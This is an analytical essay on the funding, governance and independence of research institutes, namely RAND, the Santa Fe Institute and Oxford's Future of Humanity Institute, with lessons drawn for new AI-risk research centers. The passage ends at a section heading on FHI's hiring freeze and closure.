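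In July 2026, GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* reported an award to the National Defense Research Institute that could be worth $985.6 million. The Pentagon's notice, which ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* reproduces, shows that the award itself was for $452.5 million and would reach $985.6 million only if the Pentagon used every option. The Pentagon committed no money at the time of the award. The notice also gives an estimated completion date of August 1, 2026, about a month after the award. That seems too soon for so much work, so the date is probably a mistake or the end of a short first period.

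Renewals sometimes come late. The institute's earlier contract began at the end of 2020 and had a potential term of five years, according to GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract*, but Federal Compass expected it to end in June 2026, about half a year after that term. In 2022 the Air Force extended its contract with RAND from April to September, according to HigherGov. These extensions kept the work going, but it is hard to offer researchers long appointments on a contract extended by only a few months.

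RAND's current contracts also give it less discretion than the 1946 statement did. They specify the work, the stages and the date of the final report, and RAND's accountants treat each completed study as a separate obligation. Under its current contract with RAND, the Air Force placed a single order for a study of how well drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft work with other systems. HigherGov estimates that the study needs six full-time staff. RAND's fee can also be a separate order, such as the one HigherGov lists as "Need for Fee 2025". The long contract makes further orders likely, but most of the money arrives study by study. A center that wanted the freedom of early RAND would have to negotiate a broad statement of work, since the FFRDC form does not guarantee one.

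It also does not protect a center from cuts to its sponsor's budget. NASA's spending at FFRDCs fell by $371 million in fiscal 2025. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which does most of NASA's FFRDC work, cut its research spending by $366 million. The Department of Homeland Security, one of RAND's sponsors, spent 22 percent less at FFRDCs than the year before. An FFRDC can also lose its status, as one that served the federal courts did in 2021.

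### RAND's income in 2025

RAND's income has roughly doubled since 2014, when Philanthropy Roundtable put it at $270 million. Gifts accounted for almost all the growth in the year to September 2025.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 426.5 | 426.2 |
| Gifts | 32.7 | 96.7 |
| Investment returns | 49.2 | 30.1 |
| Other income | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Total income | 510.7 | 555.7 |
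| Total expenses | 464.5 | 544.4 |

Federal agencies provided 92 percent of RAND's US contract and grant revenue, up from 89 percent the year before. RAND also has contracts with clients abroad, so federal money was at most 71 percent of its total income, which is still a large share to receive from one government. The agencies have separate budgets, so in ordinary years some can make up for lower spending by others, but a new president or a budget crisis can affect all of them at once.

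Government research contracts can end suddenly. Starting in February 2025, the Department of Education ended 108 contracts at its research institute without consulting the institute's acting director, according to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a report by Congress's auditors. It canceled some of them even though the law required the studies, and the institute later had to work out which contracts to reinstate or replace.

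RAND has savings against such a shock. Its long-term investments were worth $355 million in September 2025. Donors had restricted $145 million of this, and the board had set aside the other $210 million. RAND spends about 5 percent of the board's portion each year, based on its average value over three years. The board has also allowed an extra 2 percent in some years, and RAND used this allowance in 2022 and 2025.

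RAND took $15.3 million from these investments in 2025, which covered less than 3 percent of its expenses, whereas the Institute for Advanced Study covered about two thirds of its expenses from its endowment. RAND's investments are mainly useful as a reserve. The board's funds, together with cash and other assets that RAND could use within a year, came to $376 million, or about eight months of expenses. RAND can also borrow up to $75 million from a bank until June 2027.

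Eight months is much less than the two years that MIRI aims for, but MIRI depends on gifts that donors reconsider each year, while RAND has many contracts that end at different times. Still, if RAND lost a fifth of its federal contracts, its income would fall by up to $78 million a year, and the board's funds would run out in less than three years if it kept everyone on. A contract institute normally avoids this by laying people off when the work that funds their jobs ends.

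### Layoffs in a record year for gifts

In October 2025, RAND announced it would lay off 192 people. Seventy-three of them worked at the Santa Monica headquarters, about 9 percent of the 800 staff there (Casuso, 2025, *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*). They included policy analysts, social scientists and engineers. RAND called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said it was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier.

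The accounts for the year that had just ended suggest why. RAND had hired staff in the expectation that paid research would grow, and its expenses rose by $80 million, including $44 million in staff costs. Income from contracts and grants did not grow, so the share of expenses it covered fell from 92 percent in 2024 to 78 percent in 2025.

Gifts had nearly tripled in the same year, but donors restricted about three quarters of the new money to particular purposes or later years. As a result, RAND's restricted assets grew by $24.6 million while its unrestricted assets fell by $8.3 million. RAND cannot use a gift for a professorship at its graduate school to pay an analyst whose defense project has ended. An AI-risk center with ample total assets could have the same problem if most of its money were restricted to a few named projects.

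RAND relies on a few donors for its gifts. At the end of the year, donors had promised it another $51 million, and one donor accounted for $35 million of that, or about 68 percent.

RAND also has a headquarters it no longer needs. It built the place for 1,150 employees, and about 225 now come in on an average day. RAND still owes $85 million on the bonds that financed the construction, and it plans to lease or sell the building. The investment made sense for an institute that expected decades of steady contracts and staff in the office, but it left RAND with a large fixed cost when working habits changed.

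### Sponsors' pressure on findings

A research sponsor may want to influence the results. In 1962 two RAND consultants went to South Vietnam to study the strategic hamlet program, which moved villagers into defended settlements. A government sponsor thought their report was too gloomy and wanted to attach a two-page rebuttal to every copy. RAND refused and said it would never work for the sponsor again if the sponsor insisted. The sponsor dropped the idea. Steve Hosmer, who had recently joined RAND, tells the story in Digby's collection and adds that later events proved the consultants right.

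When the Air Force was trying to impose restrictions on RAND, Collbohm told his colleague George Tanham over martinis that he would close the institute if the secretary of the Air Force did not give in the next day. Tanham protested that many people's jobs depended on it, but Collbohm said that giving in would lead to RAND's decline. The secretary backed down.

These stories come from tributes to Collbohm, so they probably flatter him, but they show that RAND's independence depended on his willingness to lose a sponsor's money. The founders had agreed that RAND would be independent, but someone still had to defend that agreement. RAND risked only one sponsor in 1962, but the dispute with the secretary put all of RAND at risk because the Air Force paid for most of its work. An institute with several clients can stand up to one of them more often because it risks less of its income each time.

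Institutes find it harder to resist a sponsor that listens to some findings and not to others. In 1964 Guy Pauker, RAND's specialist on Southeast Asia, started a project to find out what motivated the Vietcong, the communist fighters in South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had been asking the same question. By December the researchers had analyzed more than 300 interviews and told one of McNamara's assistant secretaries that the Vietcong were highly dedicated and would be very hard to defeat. According to Pauker, McNamara's staff never passed the briefing on to him.

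Early in 1965 Collbohm put another researcher, Leon Gouré, in charge of the interviews. Gouré used them mainly to study the effects of bombing and reported that it was devastating the enemy's morale. McNamara asked to hear from Gouré after every trip. Digby remembers that Collbohm chose Gouré partly to counter claims from Pauker's project that airpower was ineffective, which would have been unwelcome to the Air Force. If Digby is right, Collbohm, who had stood up to the secretary of the Air Force, also steered a project toward the conclusion that his main client preferred. He may well have done it out of conviction, since he had spent his career in aviation, but an institute's independence from its sponsor is worth less when its leaders already share the sponsor's outlook.

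### Gifts for research on AI

RAND does much of its work on AI risk in a division called Global and Emerging Risks. In 2024, RAND researchers published a study of how AI developers could prevent the theft of their models. They also ran an experiment in which teams planned mock biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. The chatbots of 2023 made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, though today's models are far more capable.

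Private donors pay for an important part of this work. In September 2025, RAND held $18.6 million in gifts restricted to Global and Emerging Risks, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI, CHAI and MIRI, has been one of RAND's donors. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia, it gave RAND over $15 million before RAND helped draft a US executive order on AI. When the funding became public, RAND employees told Politico that they were worried about RAND's objectivity.

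The employees' concern was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy had firm views on the dangers of advanced AI and government officials may trust RAND's advice more than a donor's. A donor can influence that advice without changing any findings, by paying for more research on the risks it cares about. Officials who ask RAND for help will then find more experts on those risks than on others. The Air Force had the same kind of influence in 1946, when it made air warfare RAND's subject, but everyone knew it was the client.

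RAND routinely advises the government, however, and the order of events does not show that the money affected its advice. The biological attack experiment also counts slightly in RAND's favor, because its result did not support the fear that chatbots were already helping attackers. To show that a donor had influenced the executive order, critics would need evidence that the grant changed RAND's advice or that RAND withheld contrary research.

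The $15 million was about 3 percent of one year's income for RAND. RAND could have turned it down, but its AI researchers would have found that much harder. Although they have colleagues in other fields, a large administration and a well-known name, none of which a small center can offer, they rely on some of the same donors as the small centers. If those donors lost interest, RAND would survive, but its AI program could shrink as quickly as an independent center.

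## The Santa Fe Institute's small staff and many affiliates

The Santa Fe Institute employs about a dozen professors and has more than a hundred others on its external faculty, whose salaries come from universities and companies. Its founders originally wanted permanent professors, graduate students and an endowment of $250 million to $300 million, but in 1985 their whole budget was $83,000.

### The plan that failed

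George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began holding weekly discussions with senior colleagues in 1982. He had been advising the Reagan White House on science and thought that physical scientists should help with the messier problems of human affairs. The group settled on an institute that would have renowned scholars, grant doctorates and have no departments. According to the physicist David Pines, their models were the Salk Institute, a biology center in California, and the Institute for Advanced Study. "We thought we could do better", he recalls in *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history, by John German.

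The founders never quite agreed on how much money the institute needed. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and the first chairman of the board, wanted $300 million, which he called three "units". A vision statement from 1984 gave the figure as about $250 million. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) cites another document from that year, which put the total at $230 million. That document allotted $80 million to forty professorships, $60 million to hiring a hundred scientists, $20 million to laboratories, offices and classrooms, and the rest to other running costs. Each professorship would have had a $2 million endowment, enough for about $100,000 a year at a 5 percent payout.

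The sums were reasonable for what the founders wanted to build, but they had no donor. The Institute for Advanced Study had begun with two rich people who wanted an idea to fund, while Cowan's group had to go looking for money. Most of the gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from the group's own board. The big foundations were wary of such a new organization. In 1986 the budget was still only $97,000. Pines says the board did not formally give up the original plan until after 1991, when "it was clear we had no hope of achieving it".

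### Two workshops and three funders

The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations gave $50,000 for two founding workshops in the fall of 1984. Herb Anderson, a member of the Los Alamos group, had suggested inviting the best scientists they could find and asking what interested them. The organizers expected most to refuse, so they sent many invitations. Because about 90 percent accepted, they held two workshops instead of one. About 60 people came, at a cost of roughly $830 each.

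The workshops gave the founders a subject. According to Dillon (2001), in *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, a Harvard study based on a week of interviews there, the founders noticed that several speakers were all describing simple parts that together behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts. They called this "complexity" and deliberately left the word vague. They also gained supporters who later joined the board or came to work at the institute. Gell-Mann had dreaded telephoning busy people in other fields, but he recalls in *Early days at Santa Fe* that they nearly always asked whether they could come sooner.

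Larger grants took two more years and depended heavily on whom the founders knew. Cowan had met Al Trivelpiece, the head of research at the US Department of Energy, while advising the White House, and Trivelpiece arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation was harder to persuade. Its head, Erich Bloch, spent a day in Santa Fe without committing himself. At dinner, a former governor of New Mexico asked him how the agency could support anything new when it had experts judge other experts in their own fields. Bloch then matched the Department of Energy's money.

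The third large funder was the bank Citicorp. It had lost heavily in Latin America, and John Reed, who was about to become its chief executive, wanted to know why its economists had not seen the losses coming. He first paid for a two-week workshop in 1987 with ten economists and ten scientists. He then committed $1 million over four years to an economics program, which still exists. Its leader, the economist W. Brian Arthur, became the institute's first resident fellow.

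Each of the three funders was therefore giving about $250,000 a year. The budget had passed $1 million by 1988, so losing one funder would have taken away up to a quarter of it. That would have been a serious loss, but the institute would probably have survived it. The bigger risk was losing two at once, since the Department of Energy and Citicorp grants were both due to end in about 1991.

A new center could copy the order of the founders' steps more easily than their contacts. They ran a cheap meeting, used its success to win medium-sized grants, and hired researchers only after the money to pay them had arrived. But few groups of founders include a Nobel laureate and a White House adviser, and German's account leaves little doubt that both mattered.

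### How a small institute works, and what it costs

The Santa Fe Institute averages 12 resident faculty and 17 postdoctoral researchers, according to the recruitment notice *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute*, reproduced by appliedeconjobs. Its tax filings, published by ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, show total pay of $8.0 million in 2024, or 47 percent of expenses. The professors among its highest-paid employees earned between $188,000 and $292,000. Paying the 40 professors in the original plan $200,000 each would cost as much as the institute's total pay in 2024.

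An institute with few researchers can still need a large administrative staff. Dillon counted about 15 full-time scientists at the institute in 2001, supported by 24 administrators. Someone has to find rooms for the visitors, run the summer schools and raise money. The institute now receives more than 800 visiting scholars and artists a year, according to *Sonnet and Ian McKinnon are generous and long-time supporters of SFI science*. A center that copied this model would need to budget for administrators too, or its researchers would soon be doing the administration.

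The external faculty cost much less. In 2012 they came from 75 institutions in 16 countries (Vittitow 2013, *Soup to nuts*). Li Vigni reports that affiliates of institutes like this one often spend only a few weeks a year there. If a hundred people each came for three weeks, they would supply about as much time as six or seven full-time researchers. Their larger contribution is probably in ideas, contacts and recruits. Dunne (2013), in *Faculty Opening at Santa Fe Institute*, told colleagues that the best candidates for resident posts were usually people the institute already knew. C. Brandon Ogbunu, a biologist at Yale, became a part-time resident professor in 2025 after three years on the external faculty, which gave him and the institute time to judge the match.

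This arrangement works only if other employers pay for the affiliates' time, and those employers may have interests of their own. One of the ten external professors who joined in 2025 is a vice president at Google, according to *SFI welcomes new 2025 External Professors*. That is fairly harmless at an institute that studies cells and cities. An AI-risk center that recruited its affiliates from AI companies would get excellent expertise for almost nothing, but it would have a conflict of interest like RAND's at Douglas Aircraft.

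In 2013 the institute offered resident professors five-year terms, renewable once. These terms make room for new people and subjects, but they also push out researchers who are doing well. The physicist Mark Newman had been there for five years when Dillon visited, and was sorry that his time was nearly up. The staff disagreed about whether to offer tenure. Supporters thought longer stays would produce better collaborations, while others feared the institute would become rigid and ordinary.

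Several employees told Dillon that they liked the lack of hierarchy, but that some decisions waited too long because nobody knew whose job it was to make them. James Crutchfield, another resident physicist, worried about growth. About 50 people were in residence by then, including visitors, and he no longer knew them all. Growth can therefore harm an institute that depends on people talking to one another, even when it has the money to expand.

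#### Companies as members

Companies, governments and nonprofits can join the institute's Applied Complexity Network, which has more than 25 member organizations, according to the institute's *Applied Complexity*. Members can attend special meetings and some scientific workshops, fill five free places at the summer school, and arrange private sessions on their own problems. In a video for Complexity Explorer, the institute's teaching site, Chris Wood, who directed the network when it was called the Business Network, compared it to the corporate affiliates programs of major universities.

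The network brings in useful money, but it could not support the institute. Income from all services, which probably includes membership fees and tuition, was $1.2 million in 2024, down from $2.1 million in 2017. If all the 2024 income had come from 25 members, each would have paid about $49,000. The members also take up researchers' time. The Santa Fe Institute's 2025 advertisement for resident faculty lists outreach to the network among the job's duties, along with writing funding proposals and mentoring postdoctoral researchers.

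Li Vigni makes a more serious charge in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, arguing that the institute's way of raising money tends to turn science into a commodity and that its work on "complex adaptive systems" promotes a capitalist view of the economy. The Citicorp program shows that a company can decide which subject gets the first full-time researcher, but it is harder to show that companies shaped the conclusions. Reed wanted new approaches because the standard ones had cost his bank money, and the physicists at the 1987 workshop criticized conventional market economics, attacking the economists' belief that markets settle into equilibrium.

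#### Workshops as trials

A workshop lets the institute try a subject before it hires anyone to study it. In 1985 Gell-Mann helped lead a meeting on superstring theory, a proposed account of the most basic particles and forces. The participants were enthusiastic, but Pines thought the subject too narrow for the institute. A 1987 workshop on computational approaches to evolutionary biology was supposed to start a major research network, but didn't. The founders did establish a network in economics, but their attempts in immunology, protein structure, artificial intelligence and cognition had little lasting success.

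Most of these trials failed, but they were cheap, and ending them didn't require dismissing anyone. The Santa Fe Institute still works this way, holding more than 30 scientific meetings a year. In spring 2025 it had 13 planned for a single quarter, according to *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science* (2025).

Workshops favor subjects that make for good conversation, so two exciting weeks are weak evidence that ten years of work on a question would be productive. Li Vigni summarizes a harsh article about the institute that the journalist John Horgan published in *Scientific American* in 1995. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited the institute twice, told Horgan that artificial life, one of its best-known subjects, was "basically a fact-free science".

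#### Work without laboratories

The shortage of facts was partly due to a lack of money. Gell-Mann had wanted experiments as well as theory, though not very expensive ones. But the institute could not afford the large campus its founders had imagined, and in the early 1990s it chose a mansion in a residential part of the Santa Fe hills, which Cowan helped it buy. Some neighbors objected because they worried about traffic, further building and what might happen to the house if the institute went broke. The city approved the move but banned laboratories on the site, and the institute's vice president assured officials that the only experiments were "conducted on whiteboards and computers".

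Li Vigni argues that this history helped make complexity science a field of computer models, since dozens of later institutes copied a design that needed little more than offices. The argument is plausible but easy to overstate, because the founders were mostly physicists who already loved computers, and Li Vigni also cites their background as a cause. After Horgan's article, the institute tried to make up for its lack of laboratories. Its new president, the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg, encouraged joint projects with experimenters elsewhere.

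Computer models are cheap to run on this scale. In 2013 the institute replaced its computing cluster for $50,000. An AI-risk center of the same type could do forecasting, philosophy or policy research on a similar budget, but it would need someone else's computers, and probably a company's permission, to experiment on the most advanced AI systems.

### Gell-Mann's judgment

In *The structure at Santa Fe*, an October 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann said he had long assumed that the institute would have a considerable number of senior posts, some of them permanent, and that rich people would give $100 million to $200 million for "a new exciting adventure". Many people had given smaller amounts, but the institute had never secured a large source of private money.

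Gell-Mann thought that avoiding a large fixed staff was "probably wise". The institute could not have paid for one, but he believed that it was a good thing anyway, because a smaller staff left the institute freer to adapt. He disagreed with its latest decision, which was to have no long-term senior appointments at all. He called that "silly" and gave four reasons:

- Research contracts and similar commitments need someone who will be there to carry them out.
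- Research ideas need continuity if they are to persist.
- Senior professors will rarely leave a university for several years without reasonable assurance of a fairly long run, even if they do not expect tenure.
- Research that combines several fields favors somewhat older people, though it needs many young ones too. Youth is a greater advantage in fields with few data, many ideas and rapid change, such as mathematics or the theory of elementary particles.

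The third reason is the strongest, because a tenured professor who accepts a five-year post may have to give up a job for life. The institute can reduce the problem by taking people on leave or part time, as it did with Ogbunu, but then it shares them with their universities. The first reason matters a great deal to any center funded by grants that outlast its employees' contracts. The fourth may partly reflect Gell-Mann's own age, since he was in his late sixties. It also applies poorly to research on advanced AI, where data about the worst risks are scarce and ideas change quickly, because by his own reasoning such a field should suit the young.

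The institute has since moved somewhat toward Gell-Mann's position. The 2013 advertisement allowed one renewal of a five-year term, while the 2025 advertisement mentions "renewals" without a limit. In practice, some people had already stayed longer than ten years. The tax filings list Cris Moore as a professor in both 2014 and 2024, and Geoffrey West, who interviewed Gell-Mann in 1997 and later ran the institute, was still on the payroll in 2024. The institute now has a small group of people who stay for a long time without any guarantee and a much larger group who come and go, which is close to what Gell-Mann recommended.

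### Lean years and a $50 million pledge

A small permanent staff made it easier for the Santa Fe Institute to cut spending in the 2008 financial crisis. Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* reports that about two thirds of the institute's money then came from private sources and the rest from government grants. Its revenue the year before had been more than $11 million. The institute froze salaries, postponed the renovation of a conference room, and renegotiated the fees it paid to visitors and speakers. West, then in charge, called the cuts "a preemptive strike". He hoped the freeze would be short and that no further cuts would follow.

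The lean period lasted longer than he hoped. In an early 2011 newsletter, the Santa Fe Institute (2011) described "incredible belt tightening" and said that no fat remained in the budget. An institute with few permanent employees can cut spending quickly, but then has little left to cut. The institute expected another tight year and warned that austerity could only be a short-term tactic and that "our revenue base is the fundamental issue". It had a new grant from the Rockefeller Foundation and had added a trial membership to the Business Network.

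The kind of large gift the founders had hoped for came 37 years after they incorporated the institute. In 2021 the investor Bill Miller, a former chairman of its board, pledged $50 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Salk Institute Lands $100 Million From Qualcomm Founder*. His money supports the Miller Omega Program, which pays for people, projects and events that explore untested ideas. The institute runs the program according to values that Miller considered with its president, David Krakauer. Miller has also endowed the president's professorship, according to *Bill Miller III*. He appears to favor risky research, as the institute does, so the arrangement may cause no trouble. But it would be awkward for a president who wanted to take the institute in a direction Miller disliked.

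The tax filings for these years look alarming at first:

| $ million | Revenue | Expenses | Difference | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.3 | 10.5 | +1.8 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | 57.8 | 12.0 | +45.7 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 11.4 | 15.4 | −4.0 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 16.7 | −7.4 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 51.8 | 17.0 | +34.8 | 84.4 |

Much of the swing probably comes from how American charities record pledges. When a donor unconditionally promises money over several years, the charity records almost all of it as revenue in the year of the promise. Suppose an institute spends $15 million a year and raises $10 million a year in ordinary gifts, and a donor promises it another $25 million in five equal yearly payments. The institute reports revenue of $35 million and a $20 million surplus in the first year, then revenue of $10 million and a $5 million deficit in each of the next four. But its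 cash receipts equal its spending every year, at $15 million.

The deficits of 2022 and 2023 are therefore not a sign that the institute was failing. Together they came to $11.4 million, a quarter of the 2021 surplus. A single year's filing could mislead a reader into thinking that the institute was about to close (2023) or didn't need donors (2024). Over the five years, revenue averaged $28.5 million and expenses $14.3 million, but even these averages depend on a few very large gifts.

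In 2023 net assets fell by $33.5 million, $26 million more than the deficit, and pledge accounting does not fully explain the gap. Investment losses are an unlikely cause because stock markets rose that year. The institute may have written down or renegotiated a pledge. If it did, some of the $47.3 million in contributions it recorded in 2024 could be the same money under new terms. This is a guess, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the combined revenue of several years as new money.

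At the end of 2024, the institute's net assets equaled about five years of expenses. They could not cover its expenses for that long, because they include buildings and may include money that donors have restricted or promised but not yet paid. They are also only a third of the $250 million the founders wanted, and prices have roughly tripled since 1984.

Government money helped launch the institute but is now a minor source of its funding. The institute spent $803,341 in federal funds in 2024, or less than 5 percent of its expenses, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632* (2025). A cut in federal research budgets that would badly hurt RAND would therefore have little effect on the institute. But it now risks depending too heavily on one donor. In 1988 none of its three main funders supplied much more than a quarter of the budget, whereas Miller's pledge alone equals almost three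 years of spending at the 2024 level.

Trustees have also paid for buildings. Bill Gurley, a technology investor on the board, funded a lecture hall that opened in April 2025, according to *SFI opens new lecture hall at Miller Campus* (2025). The hall stands on an estate that the art collector Eugene Thaw donated in 2012. The institute can now hold large meetings in the hall instead of in local hotels and museums.

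So far the institute has not used its new wealth to build the large faculty in its original plan. Its expenses rose by $4.5 million between 2019 and 2024, and pay accounted for less than half of the increase. The faculty may now grow. More than 125 people applied for resident posts in the spring of 2025, at the start of a search that the institute expects to last several years. Five more professors at $200,000 each would add $1 million a year in pay, or about 6 percent of its 2024 expenses.

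## Who may hire, raise money and close an institute

The Santa Fe Institute can hire five more professors as soon as its president and trustees agree to pay for them. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could never make that kind of decision on its own. In 2020 its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring people or raising more money, even though it still had a large part of a £13.3 million grant to spend, and FHI closed about three and a half years later.

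### Five powers

An institute's independence depends mainly on who can hire staff, accept money, spend it, choose the subject and close the institute. Accepting money and spending it are separate powers because a host can delay the use of a grant that has already arrived.

| Power | RAND | Institute for Advanced Study | Santa Fe Institute | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | RAND; trustees choose the president | Trustees choose the director and approve professors; professors choose visitors | The institute; trustees choose the president | Oxford, under its own rules and pay scales |
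| Accept money | RAND, but its federal centers may not compete for ordinary federal contracts | Trustees | The institute | Oxford |
| Spend money | RAND, within its contracts and donors' restrictions | Trustees set the yearly draw; donors restrict much of it | The institute, within donors' restrictions | FHI made the plans, but the faculty released the money and approved the jobs |
| Choose the subject | Trustees set the broad field; clients order most studies | Each professor; trustees decide on new schools | President and researchers | FHI's director |
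| Close the institute | Trustees, though a sponsor can end a federal center | Trustees | Trustees | Oxford |

RAND hires whom it likes but mostly does the research its clients commission. By contrast, FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, could take up almost any question about the future of humanity but needed Oxford's agreement to hire anyone to work on it. RAND's trustees can still move the institute into a new field if they find clients there. On July 14, 1966, they voted to end its exclusive focus on military problems, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

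Whoever controls hiring can often close an institute without announcing it. FHI employed most people on contracts of two or three years. If 40 people hold three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, a complete freeze on hiring and renewals removes about 13 people a year and leaves nobody after three years. The short contracts had let FHI take chances on unusual people, but they also meant the faculty could shrink it without dismissing anyone.

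### How the boards choose trustees and directors

RAND's trustees elect their own successors. In April 2026, according to RAND (2026), they chose three new members to replace three whose terms had ended and reelected the lawyer Michael Leiter as chair. A trustee with a fixed term can still serve for many years. RAND (2007) announced the election of Peter Lowy, a real estate executive, who was on the board 19 years later, though he may not have served continuously.

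RAND's *Leadership* lists 23 trustees, including the president. At least nine have held senior posts in the US government, among them a former secretary of defense and a former secretary of homeland security, whose old departments sponsor RAND. These former officials know how to get officials in Washington to listen, but they are also likely to see most problems much as RAND's clients do. The staff have no vote on who joins the board. RAND also has several advisory boards, including one for its division on global and emerging risks, whose members can help with contacts and money but do not choose the president.

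RAND has had six presidents since 1948. The first five served for almost 15 years on average, and most handovers were calm. When Frank Collbohm announced his retirement, RAND already had a successor, Henry Rowen, according to Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand*. Santa Monica Daily Press' *RAND names new leader* reported that James Thomson, president from 1989, gave at least six months' notice before Michael Rich, a senior manager at RAND for two decades, took over in 2011. The trustees searched more widely for Rich's successor. Their search committee considered nearly 200 people and asked staff, clients and donors what kind of leader RAND needed, according to RAND (2022). It chose Jason Matheny, who came from the White House.

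At the Institute for Advanced Study, the trustees also elect new trustees and choose the director. Nine directors served between 1930 and 2022, for an average of about ten years each. The professors cannot formally dismiss a director, but they can make the job miserable. Abraham Flexner resigned as director in 1939 after professors objected that he had appointed economists without consulting the faculty.

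The Santa Fe Institute's board meets twice a year. In April 2025 it elected two investors, Ian McKinnon and Sam Peters, as chair and vice-chair for three years, according to Santa Fe Institute (2025). Both had been trustees since 2013. Bill Miller, who pledged the institute $50 million in 2021, helped introduce McKinnon to the institute and was once Peters's boss. McKinnon and his wife have made several large gifts of their own, so he hardly depends on Miller. But while a board protects an institute from a host, it may not protect it from donors. If Miller's money ever led the institute in a direction that its researchers disliked, the two trustees best placed to object would be people with long-standing ties to him.

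The same board gave the institute's president, David Krakauer, a new five-year contract. McKinnon said the trustees could then think about new areas of science and whom to invite. A fixed term also gives a board and a president a date when they can part without a quarrel. FHI had one director for all its 19 years and no board of its own that could review his work, appoint a deputy or speak for the institute when he could not.

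### RAND's clients and the power to close

Legally, only RAND's trustees can dissolve the corporation, but for many years the Air Force could have ruined it by withdrawing its money. RAND's leaders twice had to make the government back down.

Collbohm first threatened to close RAND in 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants and he didn't want to accept new restrictions. His friends later told admiring stories about the threat, and these are more or less true. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) quotes a memo by Max Golden, a deputy to the secretary of the Air Force, who had gone to Collbohm looking for a compromise. After listening to him for over an hour, Golden agreed to keep the old terms, "with a gun at our head". The memo is better evidence than the friends' stories because Golden had no wish to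 make Collbohm look good.

The threat worked because the Air Force badly wanted RAND's research. A center can use such a threat only against people who would miss its work, and Oxford's philosophers had little use for FHI's research.

The second crisis was more dangerous. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The Defense Department announced that it was canceling RAND's security clearance, which could have shut the institute down because so much of its work was secret. Newton Minow had been chairman of the trustees for only a few weeks. By his own account in *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand*, he flew straight to Washington to see David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, and brought greetings from Bill Hewlett, a fellow trustee who had founded the computer company Hewlett-Packard with Packard.

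Minow then told Packard that he would hold a news conference the next morning. He planned to explain that the Defense Department itself had sent Ellsberg to RAND and given him his top-secret clearance. Packard talked to his lawyer and admitted that the order had come from the president. He asked for a few days. Minow called off the news conference, and RAND got its clearance back.

This account is Minow's own and gives him the main role, and other people may well have helped. But as a chairman who did not work for the government, he could threaten to embarrass it, and he had a colleague on the board whom Packard could not easily ignore. Rowen, the president, resigned shortly after the leak, according to Stanford Magazine's *Public Policy Leader*. The trustees found another president, and RAND continued. When FHI's director also got into serious trouble, in 2023, nobody was in a position to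 apply similar pressure on FHI's behalf or to replace him.

### FHI outgrows its host

A small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin gave Oxford in 2005 funded FHI's first three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The figures for the main sums that followed come from Sandberg, who worked at FHI from its early days to its end.

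| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

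The first four rows total about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. The table omits some research grants, such as €2 million from the European Research Council to study how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty. It also omits $1.8 million that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI a grant about three times as large as all of FHI's main income up to 2016. FHI could use the money more or less as it wished. The donation behind the grant was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. With this funding, FHI started a two-year program for young researchers, paid for doctoral scholarships, let its staff form their own teams and grew to about 40 people.

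By then FHI was, by Ough's account, larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. The faculty had to process every job and grant for them with an office meant for a philosophy department. Its administrators could handle only a limited amount of hiring, and a large part of the 2018 grant was still unspent when the freeze began. Even if FHI had kept that grant as an endowment, the faculty could have frozen the few jobs the endowment paid for.

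Oxford's rules also limited whom FHI could hire. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so in the early years it favored candidates whose work would make sense to them. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint someone senior whose field belonged to another faculty. People without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university, were also very hard to hire. These restrictions were awkward for an institute meant to combine fields, and Sandberg says they sometimes blocked candidates from underrepresented groups.

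University pay scales made hiring at FHI harder still. In Ough's 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom remembers a Yale Law School graduate who began as an unpaid intern, with chores that included looking after the coffee machine, and later became a junior administrator on very low pay. FHI attracted some remarkable people this way, but only those who could afford to work there or cared enormously about the work.

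The best-known complaint is about a small grant that both the funder and the university had approved. It took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account at the faculty so that FHI could spend it. One administrator named this amount of work "the Oxford". At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days, which an institute with millions of pounds could easily spare. The delay did more harm than the hours of work, and a former member of Bostrom's team said the faculty once moved so slowly that FHI lost someone it wanted to hire.

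### The freeze and the closure

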